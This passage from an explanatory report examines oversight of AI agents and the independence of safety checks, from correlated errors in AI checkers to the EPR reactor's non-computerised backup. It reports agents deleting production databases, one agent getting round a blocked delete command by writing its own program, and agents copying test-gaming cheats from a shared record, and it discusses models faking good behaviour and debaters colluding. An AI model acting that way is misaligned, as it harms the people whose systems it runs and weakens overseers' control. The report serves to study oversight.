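Careful reviewers find many problems in AI-written code. According to Nolan, the evaluation organisation METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a well-known coding test. These reviewers' only job was to judge the code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and could have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database.

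None of these experiments tested people approving an agent's changes to a live service during an ordinary working day. Any company that requires approvals could test this itself by occasionally slipping in a harmless request that reviewers should refuse and counting how many refuse it.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and override and stop the system, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas,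 heating and electricity.

These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the date for this group to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties would not cover an agent that repairs a cost calculator, and they might not cover many agents that maintain the software under a critical service but are not safety components of that service.

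In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published nonbinding guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and breakers. The agencies recommend keeping people in the loop and having ways to continue safely when the AI fails. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions and warn, much as Bainbridge did, that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to work without it.

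California's Senate Bill 833, introduced in 2025, would require state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the system in real time and, with some exceptions, approve each action before the system carries it out. These overseers would receive special training.

| | What it asks of the overseer | How anyone would know that the overseer can do the job |
|---|---|---|
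| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and a working way to intervene | No required detection rate |
| CISA and partners | Involvement in decisions and retained manual skills | Voluntary, so up to the operator |
| California's SB 833 | Real-time monitoring and approval before action | Training, but no test of performance |

All three therefore call for more than the presence of an overseer, and the EU's text is the most demanding as written. But none sets a standard for how well the oversight must work. Parasuraman's volunteers had instructions, a clear display and the power to intervene, and with a consistent system they still missed about two-thirds of its failures. An organisation could probably comply with the main points of any of these texts and still have oversight that poor.

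*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and found the same gap. Green argued that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring human oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies first have to show evidence that their form of oversight works. That would be a reasonable addition to all three texts, though gathering the evidence would be slow for AI models that suppliers replace every few months.

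In a fast system, California's requirement to approve every action may also lead staff to approve actions without paying attention to them. Swissgrid was free to remove its human step when operators hardly used the tool, but an agency under California's requirement would have to keep the step.

### Limited permissions and reversible actions

Many engineers think approvals shouldn't be the first safeguard. Crane, Grigorev and Abdelwahab disagree about who is to blame for the deletions, but all three recommend giving an agent access only to what its task needs and making destructive actions reversible. These protections work equally well at any hour and don't depend on predicting what the agent will do.

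A limit on access is also stronger than a ban on particular commands, because an agent whose login cannot reach the live database cannot get around the limit by using a different command. Grigorev recalls reading about a user who had blocked the command for deleting files, only for the agent to write and run a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand but plausible, because there are many ways to delete a file.

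Making changes reversible reduces the damage from harmful changes that reviewers miss. In an invented example, an agent would make 12 disastrous changes a year, each causing a 24-hour outage. A reviewer who catches two-thirds of them leaves four outages, or 96 hours of downtime. An undo function that restores service within an hour leaves at most 12 hours of downtime without a reviewer, and at most four hours with one.

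Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those a program requests directly, and also delays the deletion of backups. Grigorev turned on two settings that protect the database from deletion and put the new website in a separate Terraform project. He also exports a nightly backup that Terraform does not control. He kept one AWS account for everything because a second would be too much work for one person. For a larger team, he would separate development from production completely.

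Permissions are not a complete safeguard, because they failed at Amazon and PocketOS. People sometimes misconfigure them, and an overly broad permission, like a badly set relay, can go unnoticed for years until something uses it. Still, a permission is much easier to test than a person's attention. An engineer can log in as the agent, try to delete a dummy database in production and see whether the system blocks the deletion.

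Tight permissions also cause false trips by blocking legitimate repairs, as happened with AWS's DevOps Agent. A repair agent needs broader permissions to be more useful in an emergency, so operators will be tempted to give it full access.

Undo functions can go wrong too. AWS saved a pointer so that operators could quickly restore an old address plan, but that pointer kept the Enactors from repairing DynamoDB. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending data to a stranger. Others can do harm before anyone reverses them. Reconnecting a power line does not help a patient whose equipment stopped during the outage, and deleting a database takes its customers offline at once, even if the company can restore it an hour later.

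This suggests keeping human approval for the few irreversible actions. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the triage agent's tool calls only read data. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and a person needs two minutes to consider each one properly, approving them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. At the same ratio, only about six of those calls would change anything, and reviewing them would take about 12 minutes.

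Somarouthu describes the reading as safe, which is mostly true, but the agent at PocketOS found its token by reading a file. The division therefore works only if the files an agent may read contain no passwords or tokens. The person who approves the remaining six changes should also see more than the agent's summary, such as a direct view of what the command would delete at that moment.

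## AI systems that check other AI systems

One person can easily handle six approvals a day, but a company may run hundreds of agents, which together produce more than people can read. The obvious remedy is to have a second AI check the first. Cloudflare already has AI reviewers check all its code. The second AI adds less safety the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Engineers measured such shared mistakes in the 1980s, in programs written by people.

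### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority answer. As with paired relays, the appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million. By the mid-1980s, some operators relied on a two-program form. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its flaps and disconnected them if their outputs drifted apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed.

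The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that separately written versions of a program fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested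 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred in programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer, because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered only one of the two ways this can happen. The specification was clear on both points, but the geometry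 was deceptively difficult.

Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Better programmers might have made fewer shared mistakes, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment shows that keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently, but it covers a single problem, so it can't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

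### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a simple explanation: some inputs are harder than others. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let q be the share of them whose version would fail on a particular input. If a company picks two of these people at random, both versions fail on that input with probability q². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

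E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q),

where E means the average over inputs and Var(q), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies. A calculation that assumes independence includes only the first term, so it is right only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is always too optimistic.

Suppose that a tenth of the inputs are hard and the rest are easy:

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Chance that one version fails | Chance that both fail |
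|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.059 | 0.0251 |

If the two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.059² = 0.0035. The actual chance is about seven times that, and nearly all of the double failures come from the hard inputs. When the first version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails is 43% rather than 6%.

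Adding versions helps less than expected for the same reason. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions makes failures about 100 times rarer, but it would make them more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

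Adding voters makes a system less reliable if most versions get enough of the same inputs wrong. For example, on an input that 60% of versions get wrong, a majority vote among three versions is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 68% of the time.

The formula applies to an AI checker if q also stands for the chance that the checker accepts a wrong output. It assumes that the same inputs are hard for both the checker and the system it checks. That is plausible for two copies of one language model, or for two models trained on much the same text, but it has to be measured.

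### Shared mistakes in language models

The largest measurement of shared errors covers more than 350 models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard it was 42%, compared with 13%.

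Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause hardly matters to an overseer, because an alarm triggered by disagreement between two of the leaderboard's models would not go off on 60% of the questions that both got wrong.

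More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This complicates the choice of a checker, since the natural choice is the best model available. In a separate exercise, Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too, which are missed detections. They also underrated stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong, which are false trips.

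In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged, using a score that is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracy, and 1 if they agree completely.

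Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a large model from Meta as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and Meta's model got 51%. Models similar to an accurate judge tend to be accurate too, so some of the preference was justified. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

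Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI checkers will miss more of the errors made by the models they check, while people also become less able to notice those errors. The evidence is correlational, and it comes from exam questions and from models that developers have since replaced.

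A more recent study suggests that the problem persists. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two to two and a half independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

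A standard formula shows why such panels stop improving as judges are added. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. A unanimous verdict from nine such judges is therefore closer to agreement between two independent judges than among nine. Questions about the meaning of sentences are often debatable, though, and judges' errors might be less correlated on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a switching plan would overload a power line.

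### Teams with and without a coordinator

Besides voting, a checker in a working team may hand out tasks, compare results and send work back. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It covered 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set, with the same total computing budget for single agents and teams.

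| Structure | How agents combine their work | Solved, all tasks | Solved, finance | Solved, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Independent team | A program joins the results together unchecked | 37% | 55% | 17% |
| Peer team | Agents debate until they agree | 48% | 61% | 33% |
| Coordinated team | One agent assigns the work and cross-checks it | 46% | 63% | 28% |
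| Hybrid team | A coordinator, plus direct talk between agents | 45% | 60% | 35% |

The best-known numbers from this study are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra computation coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced as they worked. The share of tasks that went wrong grew far less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table are similar, with independent teams failing on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. Coordinated teams failed on 54%, so the coordinator roughly undid the harm of splitting the work but did not, on average, make the team better than one agent.

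Results differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The coordinator helped most in financial analysis, where one agent could study news about regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. In the planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. The coordinator created pointless jobs in these tasks, such as having an agent check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the team used up its budget on messages.

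Some of the gain in finance came from dividing the work, not from checking it, but the coordinator clearly caught certain mistakes. Agents working alone contradicted themselves in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 9% in coordinated teams, and forgot earlier information in 16% to 25%, compared with 8%. The coordinator did less about numerical errors that built up gradually.

Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models exceed that level on many more tasks, so coordinators may now help less often. On this evidence, a coordinator seems better suited to reviewing hundreds of largely separate outage requests than to directing a sequence of switching operations on a live grid.

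Using different models in one team did not reliably help. In a small trial with 13 mixed teams, those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers did 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger member. Adding a weak model for variety can prevent some shared mistakes but introduce a larger number of ordinary ones.

### Cheating that survives rejection

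Agents in a team can also pick up faults from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping and reporting the test. It could also cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade.

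When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether the automatic test had accepted each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The automatic test is an oversight layer, and its mistake did more harm than an ordinary missed detection because accepting one cheat apparently led other agents to treat cheating as permitted.

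Replacing the automatic test with an AI reviewer solved only part of the problem. The reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. But its verdicts went into the shared record along with the code, and of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated as well. Vaid suggests that agents get a method from the record as well as permission. Every honest solution had failed the test, and the rejected cheat showed agents code that passed it.

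The same reviewer would probably have rejected most of these copies too, so the immediate harm may be wasted work rather than bad code in use. But every further cheat gives the reviewer another chance to miss one, and a single accepted cheat can set off many more. In one experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

Warnings worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so correcting a checker's mistake afterwards only partly undoes its effect.

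Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Agents were more likely to repeat a cheat when both problems were part of the same conversation.

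The choice of model mattered greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments also made honest success impossible, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. It is unknown how often a first cheat appears in a working company. But companies give their agents shared logs, code and notes, and these could spread a bad shortcut in the same way. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and leaves open whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the copying.

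### Safety methods that fail under the same conditions

Entire safety methods may also share weaknesses, beyond the particular mistakes described so far. AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several safety methods so that one can work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai point out how much this depends on the methods failing independently. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, they do so in one case in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

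Dung and Mai took seven methods for making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the methods are cheap to add to the way companies already train language models:

- People rate the model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- Another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- A weaker model supplies the examples from which a stronger one learns.

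According to Dung and Mai, five conditions threaten all three methods. AI abilities might become very advanced or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in its training to fake good behaviour. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make it misbehave generally. Judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. And a model might behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations. A company that used all three methods would therefore have three safeguards with much the same weaknesses.

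Debate and representation engineering have different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. This could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which detects and changes patterns inside the model, is not affected by collusion, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might fool it. Dung and Mai think the two methods would complement each other well, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. They also favour more research on two expensive methods that share few weaknesses, but doubt that competing companies would pay for them.

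The general argument is sound, but it rests on a table of judgments, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. One of the expensive methods, in which a person breaks each task into parts for weaker AIs, is marked in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, the layers most like those in infrastructure.

When several methods share a failure condition, they may not all fail under it. Dung and Mai count any condition that gives a method a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which could mean 5% or 95%. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten methods each fail 10% of the time overall, but each has a 90% chance of failing in one situation in 20. All ten then fail together in about 1.7% of cases. That is more than a hundred million times the rate if their failures were independent, but still only about a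 sixth of the rate for a single method.

### What an imperfect second check is worth

The same reasoning supports using AI checkers even though they share mistakes with the systems they check. In the example with hard and easy inputs, an agent that takes 1,000 actions gets about 59 of them wrong. A checker with the same weaknesses catches 34 of these errors and misses 25, while an independent checker would miss 3 or 4. The weaker checker is still useful, because the 34 errors it catches may include one that would have caused a blackout or deleted a database.

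Knight and Leveson's own results also suggest that voting can help even when programs don't fail independently. Based on their counts of joint failures, a majority vote among three of their programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, averaged over every possible group of three. A single program failed on about 700 on average, so voting would have made failures some 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson said their result did not mean that N-version programming never works. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the question for programs written by AI, likewise cites later work by Les Hatton showing that several versions can bring useful gains without being independent.

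The checker still has to prevent more harm than it causes. If it also flags 5% of the 941 correct actions, it causes 47 false trips while preventing 34 errors. In the symbols used earlier for the monitor on a grid assistant, it is worth having if 34H is greater than 47C + N, where N is the harm from new failures. When an error does much more harm than a false trip, the checker easily meets this condition unless N is large. Vaid's experiments suggest that N is not always zero, since other agents can learn how to cheat from a reviewer's published verdicts.

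A third checker with the same weaknesses would catch only about half of the 25 remaining errors, because nearly all of them occur on inputs where each checker has an even chance of failing. It would still flag correct actions about as often as the second did, so at some point adding another similar checker causes more trouble than it prevents.

The greatest danger is probably that an operator will calculate the benefit of a second AI by assuming that the two AIs' errors are independent. In this example, the operator would expect the second AI to make errors 17 times rarer, when they become only 2.4 times rarer. If the operator then overcompensated, in Sagan's sense, by dismissing the human reviewers or letting agents take riskier actions, the system could become less safe than it was with one AI.

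### How to make checkers fail differently

Buying the checker from another company is the simplest step, but it may achieve little on its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Models from rival companies still showed most of this agreement, presumably because they are trained on similar text in similar ways.

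A checker is more likely to fail on different inputs from the first AI if it works from different information or does a different job. Suppose it has the same failure rates as before, but its hard inputs are a different tenth of the total. Both then fail together on about 1 action in 1,000, instead of 25 in 1,000. This is lower than if their failures were independent, because the checker fails least often on the inputs where the first AI fails most often. A second language model that reads the first one's summary will rarely come close to this. A model that runs the proposed code on a test system, or takes its own readings from separate sensors, has a better chance, and so does a simple monitor that contains no AI.

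A checker whose failures differ from those of the system it checks can be more useful than one with a lower average failure rate. For example, a checker that misses 20% of wrong actions, whatever their difficulty, has an average failure rate more than three times that of the similar checker, which fails on only 5.9% of inputs. But it would let through 12 of the 59 wrong actions, compared with 25 for the similar checker. Dung and Mai argue similarly that, in research, a less reliable safety method often deserves priority if its failures overlap less with those of existing methods.

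Testing can make a worker and its checker less diverse. If engineers correct both with the same tests, both improve on those tests but keep the faults the tests miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson gave every program different entry tests for this reason, whereas CrowdStrike's automated tests all used the same wildcard.

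Checkers should also reach their verdicts before they see anyone else's. If they can read each other's opinions, they may agree only because they followed the first one. This recommendation draws on Vaid's experiments, in which agents changed their behaviour after reading a single label, although those agents were doing the work rather than checking it.

Operators still need to measure whether a checker fails on the same actions as the AI it checks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems in five programming languages to see whether mixing models and languages makes failures more independent. An operator could run a smaller test of this kind before relying on a checker, by collecting a few hundred actions that the working AI got wrong and counting how many the checker approves. If the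 checker has a 6% error rate on ordinary work but approves 40% of those actions, the operator should use the 40% figure to decide how much other oversight to keep.

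## The EPR reactor and its non-computerised backup

Nuclear regulators make independence between a system and its checker a condition for building a reactor. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators concluded that the EPR, a new pressurised water reactor designed by the French company Areva, did not meet this condition because its computer systems had too many connections with each other. One EPR was already under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland and another at Flamanville in France, and the utility EDF wanted to build more in Britain. In Britain, EDF and Areva agreed to add a backup that can shut the reactor down without computers. The disputed systems ran conventional software, not AI.

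### Control and safety on the same computers

A reactor's control systems run the plant in normal conditions, and its safety systems take over when something goes wrong. They trip the reactor, inserting control rods to stop the chain reaction. They also start emergency cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat after a trip. This heat is why the core at Three Mile Island could melt even though the reactor had tripped.

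The EPR's designers divided these jobs between two computer platforms, as ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the British regulator's review of the design, describes:

| System | Job | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Protection System | Trips the reactor and starts emergency equipment | Teleperm XS |
| Reactor control and limitation system | Runs the main reactor controls | Teleperm XS |
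| Safety Automation System | Manages the plant after an accident and backs up the Protection System | SPPA-T2000 |
| Process Automation System | Controls the plant in normal operation | SPPA-T2000 |
| Main operator screens | Show the state of the plant and take operators' commands | SPPA-T2000 |

The Protection System has four sets of equipment and trips the reactor when any two signal an emergency. If the sets failed independently, and each missed one emergency in 100 and gave a false signal on one quiet occasion in 100, the system would miss about 4 emergencies in a million and cause a false trip on about 6 quiet occasions in 10,000.

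All four sets run on the same platform, however, so a software fault could stop them together. The designers relied on the Safety Automation System in that case, because it runs on the other platform, SPPA-T2000. But each platform ran both control and safety functions, so a fault common to all SPPA-T2000 equipment could have disabled the plant's normal controls, the operators' main screens and the backup protection at the same time.

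### What the regulators objected to

STUK, the Finnish regulator, raised the first queries in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The British regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote to EDF and Areva in April 2009. HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009) called the design "overly complex" and warned that this could prevent approval.

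British regulators sort safety equipment into three classes, with the strictest standards for Class 1. A Class 1 system may normally send information to lower-class systems over a network but not receive any from them. The EPR's design let lower-class systems send permissions, vetoes and resets to the Protection System, which is Class 1. A fault in a computer built to lower standards could therefore, in principle, have blocked a safety action.

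HSE also found no Class 1 manual controls in the control room. An operator's command to trip the reactor appeared to pass through the Process Automation System, which was only Class 3. Sizewell B, Britain's newest reactor, by contrast had a hardwired manual trip.

In November 2009 HSE, STUK and the French regulator, ASN, took the unusual step of objecting together in public. Their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) describes a "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between control and safety systems. The regulators wrote that a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it. They let each country choose its own remedy, as long as the result was equally safe.

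A spokesman for Areva said that the request "does not call into question the safety of the reactor", according to Energy Daily. The French regulator, ASN, had expressed stronger doubts in a letter to EDF. According to a rough translation by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, ASN was not certain that EDF could build an acceptable safety case on the existing design, and asked it to start examining alternatives.

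Areva had a point, because the regulators had not identified a particular fault that would cause an accident. They objected that the links made it too hard to show that no such fault existed. That is a weaker claim, but a reasonable basis for refusing a licence, since a company that wants to build a reactor has to show that the reactor is safe.

### How much reliability software can have on paper

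HSE's other main objection was that EDF and Areva had claimed too much reliability for the Protection System. They had assumed that it would fail on only 1 in 100,000 of the occasions when the plant needed it. For a computer-based system, HSE would not normally accept a claimed failure rate lower than 1 in 10,000. When the system was assumed to be less reliable, the estimated risk from the whole plant came close to the British limits or exceeded them.

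EDF and Areva eventually lowered both figures and added the new backup:

| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection System | 1 failure in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Systems on SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | | 1 in 1,000 |
| All of them together, if independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The product in the last row is the same, but the original one required two computer systems to be exceptionally reliable and to fail independently. If just 1% of the Protection System's failures had also disabled the second system, both would have failed together about once in 10 million occasions, 100 times as often as claimed. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests this worry is realistic, and HSE noted that the same company had originally developed both platforms. For Sizewell B's most frequent faults, the combined claim for a computer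 system and a hardware backup was weaker, at 1 in 10 million.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is roughly where testing becomes impractical. A system that fails on 1 occasion in 10,000 has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of passing n random tests in a row. EDF and Areva first committed to 5,000 tests on the real equipment, which such a system would have a 61% chance of passing. ONR, which took over HSE's nuclear work in 2011, wanted 50,000. The final plan had 46,500 random tests on one of the four sets, and such a system would have only a 1% chance of passing them all.

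Supporting the original claim of 1 in 100,000 equally well would take about 465,000 tests, and directly testing a claim of 1 in a billion would take more than 4 billion. Nobody can run that many, so a claim of very high reliability has to rest on an argument that several systems fail independently. Even 46,500 passed tests are convincing only if they resemble real emergencies, including ones the designers did not think of.

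Tests are only part of what ONR requires before it gives software credit for reliability. The builders must follow strict development standards, and independent specialists must analyse the finished program. They also check that the code running on the machine matches what the programmers wrote, because the tool that translates it could introduce an error. The permitted claim then depends on the system's class:

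- Class 1: between 1 failure in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000
- Class 2: 1 in 100
- Class 3: 1 in 10

HSE's letter lists ten British safety principles that EDF and Areva had not shown that the protection systems met. Under one of them, ESS.21, designers of safety systems should avoid complexity. The principle sets no numerical limit, so "overly complex" was a judgment, though HSE supported it by citing specific links and missing controls.

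Since the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has instead asked designers of digital protection systems to assume that a common-cause failure disables the system, and then to show that the plant would remain safe or provide a different means of doing the same job. In 2023 it began to let designers use risk analysis to justify a less demanding solution. The US approach depends less on estimating how often software fails, which is an advantage when nobody can measure that rate.

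### Fewer links but more equipment

HSE closed the main issue in November 2010, after EDF and Areva had committed to the changes, but several details remained for later review. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* covered the decision. The British design changed in four main ways:

- The Protection System sends information to lower-class systems over the network but no longer receives any from them.
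- Its two-way connection with the reactor controls became one-way.
- New Class 1 screens and controls handle the commands that operators would have sent to the Protection System from their ordinary screens.
- A Non-Computerised Safety System backs up both computer platforms.

Separation was not total. A few lower-class signals still reach the Protection System through dedicated wires, and EDF and Areva had to show that these signals could not disturb it. The system's four sets also exchange data so that they can vote. ONR accepted those links after checking that they carried only the data needed for voting.

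EDF and Areva compared the two platforms more closely and found that they shared some hardware and software components. The companies agreed to replace built-in software in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in SPPA-T2000. They also set rules to keep the design teams apart, such as using different designers or teams with no direct communication. Given Knight and Leveson's results, the replaced components and the backup's different technology are probably better protection than the separate teams.

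The redesign cut the number of ways systems could affect each other, but it increased the number of systems. Adding a sixth system to the five in the first table raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 15. HSE was evidently less concerned about the number of possible pairs than about which links existed and which way information flowed. This seems right, since a system that can only send information cannot receive a bad command from the systems it reports to.

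Separation also added equipment elsewhere. Safety systems need power and ventilation, and if a shared supply failed, it could disable several of them at once. ONR's examination of such faults led to significant changes to both supplies, and the new ventilation needed two more Class 1 control systems.

### How the backup works

The backup is for an emergency in which the plant has lost all its computerised control and safety systems. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the companies' safety report, and ONR's review describe how it would work:

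1. Sensors measure conditions in the plant, including the neutrons that indicate how strongly the core is reacting.
2. Four sets of hardwired circuits in separate parts of the plant compare the measurements with fixed limits.
3. The sets exchange their results by wire, and the backup acts if any two agree.
4. It trips the reactor and the turbine, and starts some of the emergency equipment.
5. After the first 30 minutes, operators can take further action using push buttons, indicator lights and conventional gauges. They bring the plant to a safe, stable state and keep it there until the computers are working again.

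The non-computerised backup performs only the functions needed to stop the reactor, cool the fuel and contain radioactive material. Because it does not have to run the plant normally, it is much simpler than the systems it replaces in an emergency, and its engineers have fewer functions to get right.

Its circuits also balance missed detections against false trips. Before the vote, a circuit signals danger by losing power, so a broken wire counts as a vote to trip. Duplicate circuits reduce the number of false trips this causes. After the vote, the outputs need power to act, so a power failure there cannot trip a healthy reactor but could prevent a necessary trip. ONR asked the future operator to assess that risk.

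The backup is "non-computerised" in that its safety functions do not depend on software. Its circuits still combine digital and analogue components, and small computers report its status and record data. The link to the operators' ordinary screens carries information only from the backup to the screens.

The backup was least independent at its sensors. It shared some of them, and the equipment that prepares their signals, with the computerised systems. ONR warned that a common fault in this shared equipment could affect every line of protection, and EDF and Areva proposed using different types of signal equipment. A mistake in the requirements could also defeat all the systems, for example if engineers chose an unsafe limit and used it everywhere.

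When ONR finished its review in March 2013, much of this was still only planned. Areva still had to develop some of the backup's circuits, and the reliability estimates were based on existing circuits. ONR judged the approach suitable for construction but left the final proof of reliability and independence to the detailed design stage.

### Cost and delay

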